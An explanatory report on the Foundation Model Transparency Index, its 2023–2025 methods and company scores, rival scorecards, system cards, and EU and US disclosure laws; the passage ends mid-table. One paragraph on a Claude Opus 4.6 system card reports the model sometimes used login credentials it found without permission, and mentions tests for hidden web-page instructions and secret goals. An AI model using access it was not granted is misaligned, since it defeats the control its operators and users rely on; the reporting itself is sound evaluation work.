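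The 2025 edition took about a year. The team first drafted the indicators, drawing on AI research and its experience with earlier editions, then sent them to an advisory board and outside researchers for comment. The indicators cover the resources that go into a model ("upstream"), the model itself, and its use ("downstream").

| Domain | Indicators | Subjects, with the number of indicators on each | Example |
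|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | acquiring data (12), processing data (3), properties of the data (5), compute (9), methods (3), other resources (2) | "What is the cost of building the model?" |
| Model | 30 | basic information (4), access (4), capabilities (4), risks (5), safeguards in the model (5), release (8) | "Are the model's weights openly released?" |
| Downstream | 36 | usage data (5), impact (7), monitoring (7), rules for the model's behaviour (4), safeguards in use (5), rules for users (5), accountability (3) | "Does the developer disclose a whistleblower protection policy?" |

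Each indicator comes with a definition, notes on what counts as a sufficient answer and, since 2025, a sample answer that would pass. The score is a simple count,

S = s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀₀, where each sᵢ is 0 or 1.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index awards either one point or none for each indicator, whereas Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's openness scores allow half marks. All indicators count equally, so subjects with more indicators have more influence on the total. The 20 indicators on training data together count for more than twice as much as the nine on compute, and releasing a model's weights earns the same point as publishing a log of changes.

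A company can also earn points by stating that a question does not apply to it. IBM received five points for stating that it had trained on no customer data and had bought no new human-written data. On some indicators, a company gets the point if it explains that a contract forbids it to answer, as IBM did about Webhose, or that it does not have the information. Writer got the point on data workers' pay and conditions without disclosing either, by saying that it did not know its suppliers' practices.

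Explaining why information is withheld does not always earn credit. The company Writer cited confidentiality and security for giving no outsider access to its training data, but it scored 0 on the indicator for such access because, under the indicator's notes, these reasons justify withholding only narrowly defined parts of the data.

The team then selects prominent developers, trying to include a range of company types, model types and countries. In 2025 it contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to submit reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The team scored six more anyway because of their importance: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. It leaves out non-profit and academic developers, so the index does not cover Ai2's OLMo models, which are among the best documented.

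The index scores each company on one flagship model. Participating companies choose theirs in consultation with the index team, based on the resources spent on the model, its abilities and its effect on society. The 2025 edition used flagships as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Meta's Llama 4. The companies have since replaced all three with newer models, and may disclose more or less about those.

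Companies that took part had four weeks to write their reports, and up to two more if they asked. For the other six, the team searched company websites, code repositories, model cards, papers and regulatory filings, and a Chinese-speaking member reviewed material that was not in English. An AI agent built on Claude 4 searched in parallel. On average, it found more than the team on 13 indicators per company and less on eight. It did best on downstream questions, where the information was spread across many web pages, while the team did better on upstream questions, which usually required reading a few technical documents closely. The agent also returned material that only seemed relevant, so the team checked everything it found. This check was especially important because Anthropic, which makes Claude, was one of the six companies.

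Two members of the team then independently scored every company on every indicator, producing 1,300 pairs of scores. The scores matched in 89.4% of the pairs, and the two scorers settled the other 138 by discussion.

Each company received its provisional scores, with the reasons, and had a week to make a first response. Many followed up with emails and video calls. Anthropic and DeepSeek had not written reports, but they replied at this stage. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.7 points. AI21 Labs' score rose the most, by 19 points. The final score therefore depends partly on how much effort a company puts into the exchange. The public also benefits from that effort, because the team publishes the answers along with the scores.

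### One indicator, a pass and a fail

Indicator 24, on the hardware for the final training run, shows how strict the scoring is. To meet it, a developer must disclose the amount and type of the main hardware it used to build the model. The notes require the number of chips to one significant figure, so "800 NVIDIA H100 GPUs" would be enough. A developer fails if it names the chips it generally uses but not the ones it used for this model, or if it names the chips but not how many. It does not have to describe how it connected them.

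DeepSeek passes because it published the type and number of chips it used. Its technical paper on V3, the model from which it made R1, reports a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, and its later paper on R1 reports 512 of the same chips for the additional training. DeepSeek submitted no report of its own, so the index's staff found both figures in these papers.

Meta fails. In Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, the company states that training Llama 4 took 7.38 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, so the total is the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one ran:

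chips × hours = 7.38 million.

Meta's figure is consistent with 10,000 chips running for about a month or 20,000 running for about half that time, so a reader cannot tell how large its cluster was. The scorers commented that both the number and the type of chips were missing. Meta did give the type, but the missing number is enough for a fail under the notes.

In other cases, a company fails even though it has published nearly everything a reader needs. Indicator 26 asks how much energy the training used. Meta gave the power of each chip, 700 watts, and the GPU-hours, which multiply to roughly 5,200 megawatt-hours. It scored 0 because it had reported power and not energy. Indicator 21 asks for the compute of the final training run as a number of operations, with the method of measurement. IBM passed by multiplying the operations its chips performed per hour by the hours they ran:

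(6.8 × 10¹⁷) × 832,102 ≈ 5.66 × 10²³.

DeepSeek failed, and the staff noted that outsiders could estimate its compute from its published GPU-hours with some assumptions about the chips.

The scoring is this strict because, if the scorers filled in missing steps themselves, the result would depend on how hard they tried for each company. They would also be estimating a figure that the developer already knows. The disadvantage is that a company can receive a 0 either for disclosing nothing or for giving most of an answer. Readers can usually tell which from the company's report, which prints the disclosure, the score and the scorers' reason together.

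### How the method changed from 2023 to 2025

The team has changed both its questions and its way of collecting answers since the first edition.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies or groups scored | 10 | 14 of 19 contacted | 13 of 23 contacted |
| Upstream, model and downstream indicators | 32, 33, 35 | the same 100 | 34, 30, 36, mostly new or revised |
| Source of the answers | the team's search of public information | reports from the developers | seven company reports and six by the team |
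| Agreement between the two scorers | 85.2% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

In 2023 the team used only public information, which it found by reading the companies' websites and running a fixed set of Google searches. If a thorough search found nothing, the team concluded that the company had not been transparent. This method applied the same procedure to every company and rewarded those whose information was easy to find. It was also slow, and the team could have missed something.

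For the 2024 edition, the team kept the 100 indicators but asked developers to submit reports. Bommasani and colleagues gave three reasons: developers know their own models best, a direct answer is easier to score than a passage written for another purpose, and the researchers no longer had to search for the information. Developers could include facts they had never published, and the reports marked which disclosures were new. For example, Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024) lists the size of IBM's training data as 2.5 trillion tokens and marks this as not new.

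Because of this change, the second edition measured what companies were willing to publish when asked, rather than what a determined outsider could find. Developers released new information relating to 16.6 indicators on average, so the public learned more, but a good part of the rise in the average score that year, from 37 to 58, came from the new procedure.

In 2025 the team rewrote the indicators, keeping nine unchanged, adapting 36 and adding 55 new ones. Some are now much stricter. A company could previously earn a point by describing its model's abilities in terms as vague as "text generation", but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for after pre-training. To get credit for a reproducible test, a company must publish the code and prompts, whereas the old standard was unclear. Some of the new indicators cover subjects that had become more important, such as training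 data written by other models, government contracts, and the standards that let AI agents work with other software. Others concern the company itself, including its organisation chart and its plans for future models.

The revision also made some indicators easier to satisfy. Companies had disclosed nothing on certain subjects, so the team now asks for the five largest sources of data instead of every source. A developer that rents its computers may not know how much energy they used, but it can now earn the point by saying so and naming the company that knows.

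According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of companies agreed to submit reports in 2025, down from 74% in 2024. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024, but the index team had to compile them in 2025.

If the team had dropped every company that refused to write its own report, the index would have lost Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and any company expecting a low score could have avoided one by refusing. The team instead compiled these companies' reports itself. This made the scores somewhat less comparable, because the team could not find facts that a company had never published. For 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports scored a point, compared with 17% of the model indicators and 22% of the downstream indicators.

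## What the transparency scores show and how far to trust them

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) takes its title from this drop, but the scores overstate it because the 2025 edition covered different companies and used different questions. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Some citations date the 2025 edition to 2026, because a journal published the paper by Wan and colleagues that year.

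### Scores by company

The table lists all 13 companies in the 2025 edition, with any earlier scores. The last two columns show whether each company released the weights of its 2025 flagship model and whether it wrote its own report that year.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Open weights | Own report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | yes | yes |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | no | yes |
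| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | yes | yes |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | no | no |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | no | yes |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | no | yes |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | no | yes |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | yes | no |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | yes | yes |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | yes | no |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | no | no |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | no | no |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | no | no |

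Wan and colleagues divide the companies into three groups. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs average 78, the seven companies from Anthropic down to Alibaba average 36, and the bottom three average 15. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, and satisfied six indicators that no other company did.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all in the middle group, and all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one. The researchers know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures, but some members disclose very similar information. For example, Anthropic satisfied 33 of the 35 indicators that OpenAI satisfied.

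### What companies disclose least

Companies earned 27% of the available points on the resources that go into a model, 46% on the model itself and 49% on its use. The lowest-scoring subjects were the properties of the training data (15%), usage data (25%), compute (26%) and the model's impact (29%).

Even these averages make the typical company look more open than it is. The 13 companies received ten points in total on data properties, of which IBM earned five, and eight companies earned none. IBM and Writer earned 18 of the 30 points awarded on compute, and the other 11 companies averaged only 12%. IBM and Writer both built fairly cheap models. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B at $10 million, and Writer put its model's at $7–8 million. Wan and colleagues note that companies disclosed the least about compute for the models that outsiders think used the most.

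Companies were much more willing to publish test results that help sell a model. Twelve of the 13 published tests of their model's abilities, but only four published tests of its risks when they released the model, and three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. Few of these results are easy to check, since only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat their ability tests, and no company disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data.

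Ten companies disclosed none of the main facts about the environmental effects of training. Meta was the only American technology giant to disclose any. It put the emissions from training Llama 4 at 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent based on the local electricity supply, and at zero after counting its purchases of renewable energy. Both can be correct, but a reader who saw only the zero would get a very different impression.

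No company gave detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model. Wan and colleagues consider Anthropic a leader in this area because it published an analysis of a million conversations with its Claude models. Companies that sell to businesses often lack this information because their customers run the final product.

### How much disclosure fell in 2025

Five of the 14 developers in the 2024 edition were missing in 2025, and four companies were new. The average for the nine developers in both editions fell from 55.3 to 49.2, a drop of 6.1 points, while the published average fell by 17.2 points. The other 11.1 points came from the change in companies, since the five that left had averaged 62.6 and the four newcomers averaged 21.5.

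Seven of the nine companies wrote their own reports for the index in both years, and their average score fell only from 56.0 to 54.1. The other two, Anthropic and Mistral, may therefore have lost some of their points because their reports were missing.

Seven of the nine companies lost points, while IBM gained 31 and Writer gained 16. Excluding IBM, the other eight lost an average of 10.8 points. For the six companies in all three editions, the average rose from 35.8 in 2023 to 53.8 and then fell to 43.0.

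None of these calculations removes the effect of the new questions. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the new indicators, companies and reporting methods may all have contributed to the decline. A company that disclosed as much as before could have lost points under the stricter rules. The best evidence of a real decline is therefore the information that particular companies stopped publishing.

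Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and it lost points in all three parts of the index. Its technical report on Llama 2 had described which kinds of request the model should refuse. Meta published no technical report on Llama 4, and the index team found no similar description elsewhere. Meta also disclosed in its 2024 report how many chips it used, but left this out of its 2025 report.

OpenAI's score fell from 49 to 35. It named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. Its system card for GPT-4 explained how reviewers and software detected misuse and when the company banned users, while the card for o3 included much less on the subject. Even AI21 Labs, which still scored well, stopped disclosing how much data, compute and energy it used for training and how much carbon the training emitted.

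Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 is harder to interpret because the two scores are for different kinds of model. Its flagship in 2024 was Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone could download. In 2025 it was Medium 3, a closed model. Mistral did not write a report that year, and its score on the resources used to build the model fell from 15 to zero. The public knew less about Medium 3 than about Mistral 7B, but the comparison does not show that Mistral became more secretive about the same kind of product.

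Meta and OpenAI clearly disclosed less about their flagship models than before. The evidence that the industry as a whole disclosed less is weaker, and a 17-point drop greatly overstates the change.

### Whether open developers disclose more

Openness and transparency appeared strongly linked in the first edition of the index. According to Stanford CRFM (2023), two of the three developers with open models took the top two places, and the third came a close fourth. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues found that the median open developer scored 5.5 points more than the median closed one. Open developers still scored higher on average in 2025, but that lead depends heavily on IBM.

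| Comparison in 2025 | Open | Closed | Open lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all companies | 50.0 | 34.9 | 15.1 |
| Average without IBM | 38.8 | 34.9 | 3.9 |
| Average without IBM or Writer | 38.8 | 29.6 | 9.2 |
| Median of all companies | 32 | 37 | −5 |

Removing only IBM is a harsh test because it takes the best company from the open group and none from the closed group. If Writer, the best closed developer, is also removed, open developers lead by nine points. The medians, however, favour closed developers. With five companies in one group and eight in the other, these results do not establish that open developers are generally more transparent. A company's release of its weights is weak evidence of what else it has disclosed.

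IBM has a similar effect on other comparisons. American companies led the rest by 7.5 points, but by only one point without IBM. Companies that signed the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, led those that didn't by 11 points, but by four without IBM.

The difference between business models is more robust. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that serve mainly consumers averaged 23. Without IBM, the business-focused group still averaged 59. All four wrote their own reports, which probably helped, but so did Google, OpenAI and Meta, which averaged only 36. Wan and colleagues think that business customers demand more information. That is plausible, but four companies is a small sample, and Amazon scored 39 despite selling to businesses.

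### Objections to the index

In 2023 EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, published a detailed criticism called *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*. Its four authors had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that had, so they had a stake in that model's score. They gave it 85 points, compared with 53 in the index.

Critics mainly complained that the index measured how well a company documented a commercial product, with little regard for what researchers mean by transparency. Releasing the weights and giving access to the training data were worth only three of the 100 points. GPT-4 scored 48, although OpenAI had disclosed nothing of substance about how it built the model. The index team replied that releasing weights helped a developer satisfy six indicators. EleutherAI found that GPT-4 satisfied five of them even though OpenAI had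 not released the model's weights.

EleutherAI is right that a researcher should not use the total score to choose a model to study. The ranking of companies is fairly robust to changes in how the indicators are weighted. The 2025 paper also gives each company's average percentage over 15 large subjects, which gives each subject the same weight however many indicators it has. By this measure IBM gets 93, Writer 69, AI21 Labs 64 and Anthropic 52, so the top four stay in the same order. Amazon passes Google, Meta passes DeepSeek, and xAI moves just ahead of Midjourney, with which it had tied on the total score. This test cannot show how the ranking would change if the index included other indicators.

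Some of the 2023 questions made little sense for research projects. EleutherAI counted more than ten that did not apply to BLOOMZ, such as how many people the model affected, which nobody can know when users run their own copies. The index team offered points to developers who stated that they did not store or sell user data, but EleutherAI thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny every practice someone might later ask about. The index covers only companies and scored BLOOMZ as a Hugging Face model, although EleutherAI pointed out that a wider collaboration had built it.

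The team has since fixed several other problems that EleutherAI raised, such as overlapping questions and the penalty for developers that rent computers and do not know how much energy those computers use. In 2023 the team missed the owner of BLOOMZ's computers, although the model's paper named the owner. Such mistakes are less likely when developers write the reports themselves. Nathan Lambert, one of EleutherAI's four authors, later reviewed the 2025 indicators.

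EleutherAI called the index "mostly pay-to-win" because it expected large companies to hire people to write documents for every indicator, which small competitors could not afford. The 2025 scores do not support this prediction. The six established technology firms averaged 41.0 and the seven start-ups 40.4. Wan and colleagues report a larger gap, 46.4 against 35.6, but their average for established firms leaves out xAI, which they list as one.

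Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the others averaged 25. To check whether the reports alone explained this gap, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only by publishing something anyone can find, such as its weights or terms of use. Companies with their own reports satisfied 4.6 of the six on average, and the others satisfied 3.5. Companies without their own reports therefore seem to be less transparent, but probably by less than their total scores suggest.

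**Accuracy.** The index scores what a company states, and a statement can be wrong. Bommasani and colleagues cite Writer's 2024 figures as an example of new information: 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips running for 74 days, or 910,000 chip-hours. These numbers do not agree, because

1,024 × 74 × 24 ≈ 1.82 million chip-hours,

which is twice as many. Writer also reported using 812 megawatt-hours of energy. That works out at about 450 watts per chip for the larger total and 890 for the smaller. The chip's rated maximum is about 400 watts, so the larger total is probably right and someone made a mistake in the smaller one. A reader can find this mistake only because Writer published several related figures, which is a good argument for detailed disclosure. The index does not take points away for inconsistency, and most statements, such as a description of how a company handles complaints, are much harder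 to check.

A true statement may still tell readers very little. EleutherAI argued that a company does not become more transparent by writing 50 pages about harms its model might cause, just as a gun company does not by handing out leaflets about injuries. This criticism is fair for general lists of risks, but less so for the results of a developer's own tests, which outsiders often cannot get any other way. In 2025 nine companies listed the risks they had considered, but only four published test results at release, so companies seem to prefer the points that are easier to earn.

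IBM's answers in 2025 contain substantial facts, including a breakdown of what its model cost, although nearly all of them follow the format of the index's sample answers and so may look written to score well. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues admitted that they usually rounded up an answer that deserved half a point. The stricter standards of 2025 are partly a response to this.

Each score is best read as describing one product at one time. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that a company might nominate its best-documented model as its flagship, and that they could not verify from outside which model mattered most. The 2025 index scored OpenAI on o3, so the score does not reflect what OpenAI later published about its open-weight GPT-OSS models.

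EleutherAI wanted the index to show how uncertain its scores were. In 2025 the two scorers initially disagreed on about 11 of each company's 100 indicators. If each of these was equally likely to be scored either way, chance would typically shift a company's total by one or two points. The gap between Google's 41 and Amazon's 39 therefore means little, but the gap between IBM and Meta is too large for any plausible scoring error to explain.

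### Whether the index changed behaviour

The index has led companies to publish new information. Developers made 233 new disclosures in the 2024 edition, or 16.6 each on average. These added 14.2 points to the average score, about two-thirds of that year's rise. AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2, the model the index had scored it on, and Writer disclosed its compute and energy use for the first time.

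Some of the new information was unimportant. The largest share concerned the people who produce training data, mostly because several companies said they employed no outside workers for this. OpenAI's only new disclosure was about detecting text written by its models. It said it had withdrawn its detector because the tool was inaccurate, and that it could not detect text from GPT-4.

It is less clear that being ranked makes a company more open. If it did, companies from the first edition should have done better in the second than companies new to the index, but Bommasani and colleagues found a difference of only about one point. The face-recognition audits that inspired this comparison had found a much larger difference. The comparison is imperfect because the newcomers could read the questions and the first results before they answered. Still, it suggests that asking companies directly had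 more effect than having ranked them before. Some companies also said they took part because their customers wanted the information.

The 2025 edition offers mixed evidence on whether the index leads companies to disclose more. IBM and Writer disclosed considerably more than in 2024. Some companies described for the first time how they protect their model weights from theft, in response to a question in the index. An earlier study had found that 11 of 16 companies that promised the Biden administration to protect their weights had published nothing about how they did so by the end of 2024. But AI21 Labs, Meta and OpenAI withheld kinds of information they had disclosed a year earlier, and far fewer companies agreed to write reports.

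Part of the reason may be that disclosing information about one model does not commit a company to disclosing anything about the next. AI21 Labs' figures for Jurassic-2 remained public, but the company had to decide again what to publish about its newer model, Jamba. A ranking can influence that decision only if the company cares where it ranks, and most of the largest companies seem content to rank in the middle.

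### Other scorecards

Other groups have graded companies or models on narrower questions, and their rankings often differ from the index's. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined how well nine model providers disclose changes to their models after launch. OpenAI came first with 23 of 37 points and Meta last with 8, and the average was 16.4.

OpenAI was only seventh of 13 in the 2025 transparency index, but the two results are compatible because the index has just a few questions on updates, and all 13 companies earned the point for publishing a log of changes. *Silent Updates* covers updates in much more detail, so it can distinguish companies that the broader index rates equally. It also graded seven companies that host other developers' models. Six of them met three of its four criteria. Their main failing was not fully disclosing changes that could affect the model's answers, such as quantization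 or an update by the original developer.

*MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for models used in government, scores models instead of companies. It rates 39 models on 21 questions drawn from the documentation requirements of the EU's AI Act, with a maximum score of 42. The Swiss model Apertus 70B came first with 38. Its makers had designed it with the Act in mind, which probably helped. Eight models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft tied for third place with 31, and the average was 26.9.

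The table compares these results with the 2025 transparency index and the European Open Source AI Index, which scores how open a release is.

| Scorecard | What it measures | First place | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | a company's disclosures about its flagship | IBM | 7th of 13 (o3) | 9th of 13 (Llama 4) |
| *Silent Updates* | disclosure of changes after launch | OpenAI | 1st of 9 | 9th of 9 |
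| *MÖVE* | a model's documentation | Apertus 70B | tied 3rd of 39 (GPT-OSS) | tied 3rd of 39 (Llama 3.2) |
| European Open Source AI Index, August 2026 | openness of a release | YuLan-Mini | 61st of 123 (GPT-OSS) | 86th of 123 (Llama 4) |

Meta's results differ partly because *MÖVE* scored two small Llama 3.2 models, while the transparency index scored Llama 4. OpenAI's GPT-OSS ties for third on documentation but ranks 61st for openness, since a developer can document a model thoroughly without releasing its data or code. Apertus does well on both lists that include it, but the transparency index does not cover it.

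Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies, looks at what happens after a model's release. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 documents from or about 13 providers for its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). They assessed whether the providers share information about usage, support research on their models' effects on society, and report incidents and violations of their policies. These subjects overlap with those on which companies scored worst in the transparency index, and Pratt and Tanjaya also found uneven progress.

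The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on how they manage the risks of their models, and disclosure is only part of that. A company that openly admits to weak safety practices could do well on a transparency index and badly on this one.

Partnership on AI also observes that providers increasingly share information privately, and that recent laws and voluntary commitments encourage this. A regulator may therefore learn more about a model while the public learns less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index counts only public information, so a company that moved its disclosures from its website to a regulator would lose points, even if the regulator could then supervise it better.

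## Disclosure norms and disclosure laws

Until 2025, developers of foundation models mostly decided for themselves what to disclose. Researchers had proposed standard documents in 2018 and 2019, and companies used the parts that suited them. Laws in the European Union and California now require developers to publish some information and to give other information only to regulators, who keep it confidential.

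### From datasheets to system cards

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. In a datasheet, the dataset's creators answer a standard list of questions, such as why they made the dataset, how they collected it and what it should not be used for. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues published a proposal for model cards, which are similar documents for trained models. A model card includes separate accuracy figures for different groups of people, because a good average can hide poor results for one of them.

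Model cards became common but far from universal. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of Hugging Face in which only 44.2% of models had one. The cards varied widely in structure and content.

OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in 2023, and other leading developers now publish them for their main models. A system card covers both the model and the product built on it, including the product's filters and other safeguards, and consists largely of test results. Readers now learn more about how a model behaves than they did before, but less about how the developer made it.

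Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reports in about 200 pages on tests of whether the model would help someone make biological weapons, follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page, or secretly pursue a goal of its own. Some results are unflattering. For example, the model sometimes used login credentials it had found and had no permission to use. The card gives little detail about the training data beyond the broad types: public web pages, data from other companies, contractors' work, conversations of users who agreed to it, and text written by models. It does not give the number of parameters, the amount of data, the names of the main datasets, or the compute and energy used in training.

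Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, is similarly vague about data. Its list of sources, quoted in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, includes data that Google "acquires or generates in the course of its business operations", a description that could cover almost anything.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put a "general-purpose AI model" on the European market, wherever they are based. The term covers much the same models as "foundation model". The law calls the company responsible a provider, and this is usually the developer. The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four duties for providers:

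- write technical documentation, and give it to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities when they ask for it
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to recognise when owners have reserved their rights
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using the AI Office's template

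Only the summary has to be public. The documentation for regulators is much more detailed. Under the legal text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it must give the model's architecture and number of parameters, the reasons for the main design choices, the origin and filtering of the data, the training compute and the energy used. Most of what Anthropic left out of its system card is on this list. Companies that build on the model should also learn its architecture, number of parameters and data origins, but the provider may protect trade secrets.

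**The open-source exemption.** A provider does not have to write either set of documentation if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. These conditions are much easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's definition, which also requires training code. DeepSeek-R1 fails that definition but seems to meet these conditions. Kimi K3 probably does not, because Moonshot's licence requires some companies to sign a commercial agreement, and the European Commission's guidelines do not accept such terms as free and open source. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

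Providers of open-source models still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* confirms the summary requirement. The rule makes sense, since nobody can find out from the weights which books or websites a developer used.

Providers lose the exemption if their model poses a "systemic risk", meaning it is capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The law presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because a large number of businesses use it.

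The usual estimate of training compute, six times the active parameters times the training tokens, shows where the line falls. DeepSeek's V3, the base of R1, has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

or a third of the threshold. A model with 104 billion active parameters, as Kimi K3.1 Pro has, would cross it after about 16 trillion tokens. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 have therefore probably lost the exemption, whatever their licences.

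Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must protect the models against theft and hacking and report serious incidents to the AI Office. They do not have to publish any of this, but the Commission must publish a list of the models.

Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code was published in July 2025 and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Providers that don't follow it have to convince the Commission in another way. According to CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*, Google and OpenAI agreed to sign, while Meta refused and argued that the rules stifle innovation. The Code adds little public information because signatories send their safety frameworks and test reports to the AI Office and publish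 summaries only where needed to deal with a systemic risk.

The four duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, described in Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but left the four duties in place.

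The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model through an API or by inspecting its source code, and order a provider to fix a problem or withdraw the model. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows it to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or giving misleading answers. An order to withdraw an open-weight model would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

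The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so he has seen the process from their side and earns money from it.

### An open and a closed developer compared

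Suppose that one company releases a model's weights under the MIT licence and another sells access to its model. Each model has 50 billion active parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Each company then builds a larger model with 200 billion active parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens using 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The table shows what the EU requires of each company, assuming that the Commission does not designate the smaller models as posing systemic risk and accepts no exception for the larger ones.

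| | Closed, smaller | Open, smaller | Closed, larger | Open, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of training content | public | public | public | public |
| Weights, architecture, information on use | no duty to publish | public, to keep the exemption | no duty to publish | no duty to publish |
| Copyright policy | required | required | required | required |
| Documentation for regulators | on request | exempt | on request | on request |
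| Documentation for companies that build on the model | required | exempt | required | required |
| Reports of serious incidents | no duty | no duty | to the AI Office | to the AI Office |

The closed company has to publish only the summary of its training data, whichever model it is selling. With the smaller model, the open company publishes more but has to tell regulators less. This is reasonable for the architecture, which anyone can inspect, but less so for the training data, which the closed company has to document in detail for regulators and the open company only has to summarize.

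With the larger model, both companies have the same duties, but some will be harder for the open company to meet. A company that serves its own model can search its records for serious incidents, but the open company cannot see what people do with downloaded copies. Tanjaya and Pratt's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* lists the scattered use of open models as one of five main obstacles to collecting information about a model's effects.

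### What American law requires

California has two disclosure laws, both in force since 1 January 2026. The first, SB 53, applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. With each new model of this size, they must publish basic facts such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions.

SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. For each new model, they must summarise their assessment of these risks and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They can put all this in a system card, so the law has made part of a voluntary practice compulsory. They may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security.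 SB 53 does not require them to disclose anything about training data.

Some information required by SB 53 goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Large developers must also submit regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The public cannot obtain these reports through the state's public records law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers, including for breaking their own frameworks. SB 53 has no exemption for open models.

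California's second law, AB 2013, covers training data and has no size threshold. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, explains that developers of generative AI must publish a "high-level summary" in twelve categories. These include the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned them, and whether they contain copyrighted or private material. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general unfair competition law. xAI argued in court that the law violates the US Constitution by forcing it to reveal trade secrets and to speak. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI appealed.

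New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments have since brought it close to SB 53. The act gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Federal politicians have tried to override such state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would replace conflicting state rules. The United States had no general federal disclosure law for foundation models at the time, and an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Orr still treated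 AB 2013 as current law in late October 2026.

| Law | Who it covers | Public | Regulators only | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
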